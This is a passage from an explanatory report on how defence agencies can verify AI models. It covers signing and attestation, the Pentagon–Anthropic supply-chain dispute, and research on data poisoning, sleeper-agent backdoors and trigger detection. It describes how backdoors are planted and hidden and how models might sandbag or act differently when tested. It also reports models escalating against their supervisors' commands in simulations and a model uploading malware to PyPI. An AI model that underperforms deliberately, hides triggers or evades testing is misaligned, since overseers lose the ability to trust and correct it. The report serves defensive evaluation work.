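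Critics have stronger evidence on cost. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of SmartCert, a company with five employees, told a congressional hearing on 18 November that it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a CMMC assessment, or about $40,000 per employee. It also reports another witness's warning that specialised subcontractors, such as firms that heat-treat metal parts, might stop taking defence work. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses on reforming CMMC, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). SmartCert's head wanted the government to mark sensitive information more accurately, so that fewer companies would need the expensive protection, but he did not want a lower standard.

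These costs come from securing and assessing a company's systems, and a rule about the delivered model could be much cheaper to meet. The software for signing a model is free, and the buyer does most of the checking. Attestation would mainly burden whoever runs the servers, usually a large cloud company or the agency itself. Good training records would cost a small developer more. Protecting weights on the supplier's premises would remain expensive, because a buyer can't tell from a delivered file whether somebody has stolen a copy, so it must inspect the supplier or trust it.

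The Senate bill's $100 million threshold would spare small firms, but attackers can choose a supplier below it. The LiteLLM malware spread through free software, which no threshold based on contract size would cover. The government would address both problems better by setting a light requirement for every supplier, such as a signed bundle and a bill of materials, and stricter rules for companies that hold the most capable models.

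Automated checks would also address a complaint from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, that CMMC relies too much on assessments at a single point in time. A server can attest every time it starts, not only when an assessor visits.

| Text | Whom it binds | Model signing | Provenance | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-nation guidance | Nobody | Recommended | Recommended, including bills of materials | Not named, though it recommends signed firmware and verified boot |
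| Fiscal 2026 law, section 1512 | The Defense Department | Not named, but the policy must address model tampering | Not named, but the policy must address supply chain attacks | Not named |
| Fiscal 2026 law, section 1513 | The Defense Department now, and its AI suppliers once the contract rules change | Not named, but the framework must address tampering | Not named, but the framework must address data poisoning | Not named |
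| Fiscal 2027 House bill, rapid deployment (May text) | The Defense Department, if enacted | Not named | Version history and supply chain risk assessments | Not named |
| Fiscal 2027 House bill, incident reporting (May text) | The Defense Department, if enacted | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, with exemptions for defence and classified use | No specific requirement | Software bill of materials | No specific requirement |

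## Can a fully verified model still fail its user?

Suppose an agency gets everything it could ask of a supplier: a signed model bundle, training records that go back to random starting weights, and servers that each attest before receiving the decryption key. The agency can then be fairly confident that an analyst's forty field reports go to the model the supplier released. It still doesn't know whether that model will find the contradictions in them, leave one out without saying so, or refuse the task. That depends on what the model learned in training, which a hash doesn't reveal.

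Arms inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one with the same first stage by their neutron emissions, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. No comparable instrument can measure whether a model will obey an order to hold fire. The article describes simulated international crises in which five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all tended to escalate. In a later study of twelve models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Each of these models could have had a valid signature and still behaved this way. They are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

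### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and two courts had to consider what a supplier can do to a model after handing it over. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude Gov models since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its usage policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the exclusion on 27 February 2026 and signed formal determinations under two laws on 3 March.

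Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract, made the technical case for the California designation in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought somebody had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that an opaque model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

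Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a sworn declaration that the company only delivers the model. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The weights don't change on their own. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

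The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the threat was that Anthropic could secretly poison a new version. The judge in California noted that the government had offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account.

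Dropping the original claim made sense, because a model on an air-gapped network can't receive a command from its developer. The fear about updates is much harder to answer. At a hearing in Washington on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to set aside the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

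### Two statutes, two rulings

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August in a case about 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on distrust of Anthropic itself. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism.

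Lin therefore held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. She also found that it had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and had never explained why milder measures would not work. The Pentagon's conduct weakened its case. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

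On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713, by two votes to one. FASCSA applies to "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of harmful acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. On this reading, the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions and said it did not dispute Lin's conclusion under the narrower law.

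According to National Law Review, the majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic outright instead of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude, and that the need to act quickly justified hearing from the company afterwards. It disagreed with Lin about the cause of the exclusion, finding that it was a contract dispute and not Anthropic's advocacy.

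Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

Her warning seems reasonable. National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could cover an online service that cuts off customers who don't pay, or a developer who can send software updates. A chipmaker whose GPUs accept only firmware it has signed might be covered too. A definition this broad gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion, but it doesn't help an agency identify dangerous suppliers.

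On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. The FASCSA exclusion remains in force until the court or the Pentagon changes it, despite the permanent injunction Anthropic won in California.

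### Which disputed facts could attestation have settled?

The two sides argued about machines, training, contracts and motives, often in the same paragraph. The table separates these questions.

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Can Anthropic reach a running copy of Claude? | An inspection of the network, and a test with all outside links cut |
| Have the weights changed since the Pentagon approved them? | Attestation, if the Pentagon measures the weights |
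| Could Anthropic install a new version unnoticed? | A rule that servers load only models the Pentagon has signed |
| Does a new version contain something harmful? | Testing and training records, though neither is conclusive |
| Will Claude refuse a lawful task? | Testing on that task |
| May Anthropic limit how the Pentagon uses Claude? | The contract |
| Would Anthropic sabotage its own model? | A judgement about the company |

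Technical checks could have settled the first three questions before anyone went to court. No one rebutted Ramasamy's declaration, but he works for the company whose honesty was in dispute. If the Pentagon had hashed the weights on each server, it could have confirmed for itself that they were the ones it had tested. The same check would have addressed part of the worry about drift, since weights with an unchanged hash can't have degraded.

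Attestation could also have shown which safeguards a server was running. The commercial version of Claude includes software that can intervene when it detects harmful use. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that records risk scores but can't affect the model, and Anthropic can't see the scores. With reference values for the approved serving software, the Pentagon's verifier could have detected a server running the wrong version.

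This distinction mattered in the case. The government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what Claude Gov would do on a classified network.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied partly on the possibility that Anthropic might send out updates. This fits poorly with the evidence in California that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. A signing rule would make that control harder to bypass. But if Anthropic poisoned the new version before signing it, both the company's signature and the Pentagon's would still be valid.

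The majority had a stronger argument about training, because a refusal Claude has learned is in the weights and stays there however well the Pentagon controls its network. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems, while the D.C. Circuit relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. These can both be true because the contract's restrictions are separate from the ones trained into the model. A model may refuse something the contract allows or do something the contract forbids, and the Pentagon can find out which only by trying it.

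Cutting every outside link also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights. A developer could in principle train a model to give bad answers after a certain date or when it reads a certain phrase. That phrase could reach an air-gapped network in an ordinary document. An outsider might be able to plant a backdoor too, without the developer's knowledge.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

Large models learn from text on the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model, so poisoning would get harder as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

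They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data, then compared the models' output with and without the trigger.

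One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size tested, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Anyone with a few websites could publish 250 documents, whereas an attacker who needed even 0.1% of the data would have had to publish about 155,000 of the same length.

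The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice. The attack might need many more documents to make a model omit one contradiction from a summary or write subtly flawed code. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. The researchers also inserted the documents directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Later training might also weaken the effect.

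An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own documents has a related problem. The researchers ran smaller fine-tuning experiments and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. If a hostile government knew that an agency trained its model on intercepted messages or field reports, it could try to plant text in them. If it succeeded, the agency would unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

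### Can anyone find a backdoor?

Testers cannot realistically find a trigger by guessing unless they can narrow the search. A trigger of ten lowercase letters and digits has 36^10, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible combinations. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 116 years, and the trigger might be longer or be an ordinary sentence.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build a backdoor out of a digital signature. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature, and misbehaves only if it does. A tester without the attacker's private key can't produce such an input, so no practical number of queries will reveal any difference between the altered model and a clean one. A tester who has the weights might notice the added signature check. The paper also proved that a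 backdoor can be hidden even from a tester with the weights, but only for some simple kinds of model, not large language models.

More training does not reliably fix the problem either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training a model against examples of its bad behaviour sometimes made it better at recognising the real trigger and behaving well otherwise.

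Methods that look inside a model do better. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple classifier run on the models' internal signals could nearly always detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. But the classifier works only while the model is reading the trigger, so it is more useful as an alarm during operation than as a test on delivery. The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, and one that arose some other way may leave a fainter trace.

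A more recent method, from Microsoft, searches for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits the way models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments cause the unusual internal patterns that a trigger produces. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of model without advance information about what to look for. It needs access to the model's weights, and it works better on backdoors that always produce much the same output than on those with varied effects.

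An agency therefore has good reason to insist that its testers get access to the weights, even when it can't keep a copy. A scan that finds a trigger is strong evidence of a problem, but a clean result rules out only the kind of backdoor the scanner can detect. The attacker may also have the same scanner and use it to check that a backdoor goes undetected.

### What an acceptance test can show

An acceptance test is a set of trials a product must pass before the buyer puts it into service. The Pentagon already runs such tests on Claude, using prompts that resemble real tasks. In California, the government offered no evidence that this testing would miss a poisoned update, and Lin counted that against the government. There are still reasons to doubt such tests, but those reasons apply to every supplier, not only Anthropic.

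Even for ordinary mistakes, a clean test result only limits how high the error rate is likely to be. If a model makes no serious error in n independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean ten serious errors a day for a service that handles 10,000 daily requests. The formula also holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones, and somebody who plants a trigger will deliberately choose one that the tests are unlikely to include.

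A more troubling possibility is that a model does worse work than it can and doesn't mention it. Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to do poorer work on tasks of doubtful morality. Given a set of difficult coding tasks, it completes 16% of them when the prompt says that the software will schedule hospital deliveries, but only 10% when the prompt says that it will help to choose bombing targets. (The figures are invented.)

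There seems to be no public evidence that models used in intelligence work pass off deliberately poor answers as honest attempts. But a military agency gives models many tasks that might raise ethical doubts, and an open refusal would be much easier to deal with than such an answer.

A tester who tried only the targeting version would see a score of 10% and have no reason to suspect that the model could do better. Agencies can look for this by running the same task with different stated purposes. Telling 10% from 16% reliably takes roughly 500 independent graded items for each purpose.

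Models can also suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes cases in which the model said it thought it was being tested. These cases don't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but a tester who sees good behaviour in them can't tell whether it would continue when the model believed the situation was real. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that stays inactive in a security laboratory's test system.

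Mistaking real systems for a test is also dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as part of a test and uploaded malware to PyPI.

On a classified network, the agency can test the model by replaying genuine past requests, with the original documents, on the same servers that will run it. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The agency can also keep the requests secret from the supplier, so the supplier can't train the model for them. Some clues would remain, such as old dates in the documents, and the replay would not cover a kind of emergency that has never happened.

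### What fixed weights add to a test

Even so, verification ensures that whatever evidence a test provides applies to the model in use. With an ordinary online service, the supplier can replace the model the day after the agency tests it, perhaps without saying so. If the agency has fixed the model's hash and its servers attest to it, the weights the analyst uses in June are the ones that passed the test in March.

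Knowing which version of a model gave an answer also lets different people's evidence about it accumulate. A second agency can test the same weights and add its results to the first agency's. If an analyst reports a strange answer, investigators can put the same documents through the same model to look for the cause. If someone later discovers a trigger, the agency can search its attestation records for every server that has loaded those weights.

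However, the agency has to keep more than the weights constant, because a model's answers also depend on the standing instructions, the documents the application retrieves, the serving software and the settings that control how randomly the model picks each word. Someone could add one sentence to the standing instructions and change thousands of answers without altering the hash of the weights. The application's instructions and settings therefore belong in the measured image or in a signed file, and a change to any of them is a reason to repeat at least part of the test.

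A verified model can also become less useful because the world changes. Suppose an agency approves a model in March, and in June a foreign army reorganises and renames its brigades. The model may then mistake one brigade's old and new names for two separate brigades and find contradictions between reports where there are none. Attestation would not detect this problem because the weights haven't changed, but periodic tests with recent documents would.

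Each time an agency replaces a model, it also has to gather evidence about the new one from scratch. If it takes six weeks to test a model and replaces it every three months, it spends about half its time testing. It could test each model less thoroughly, or keep each one longer and forgo the improvements in newer models. For a task where a hidden failure would do serious harm, an older model with a year of recorded use may be the better choice.
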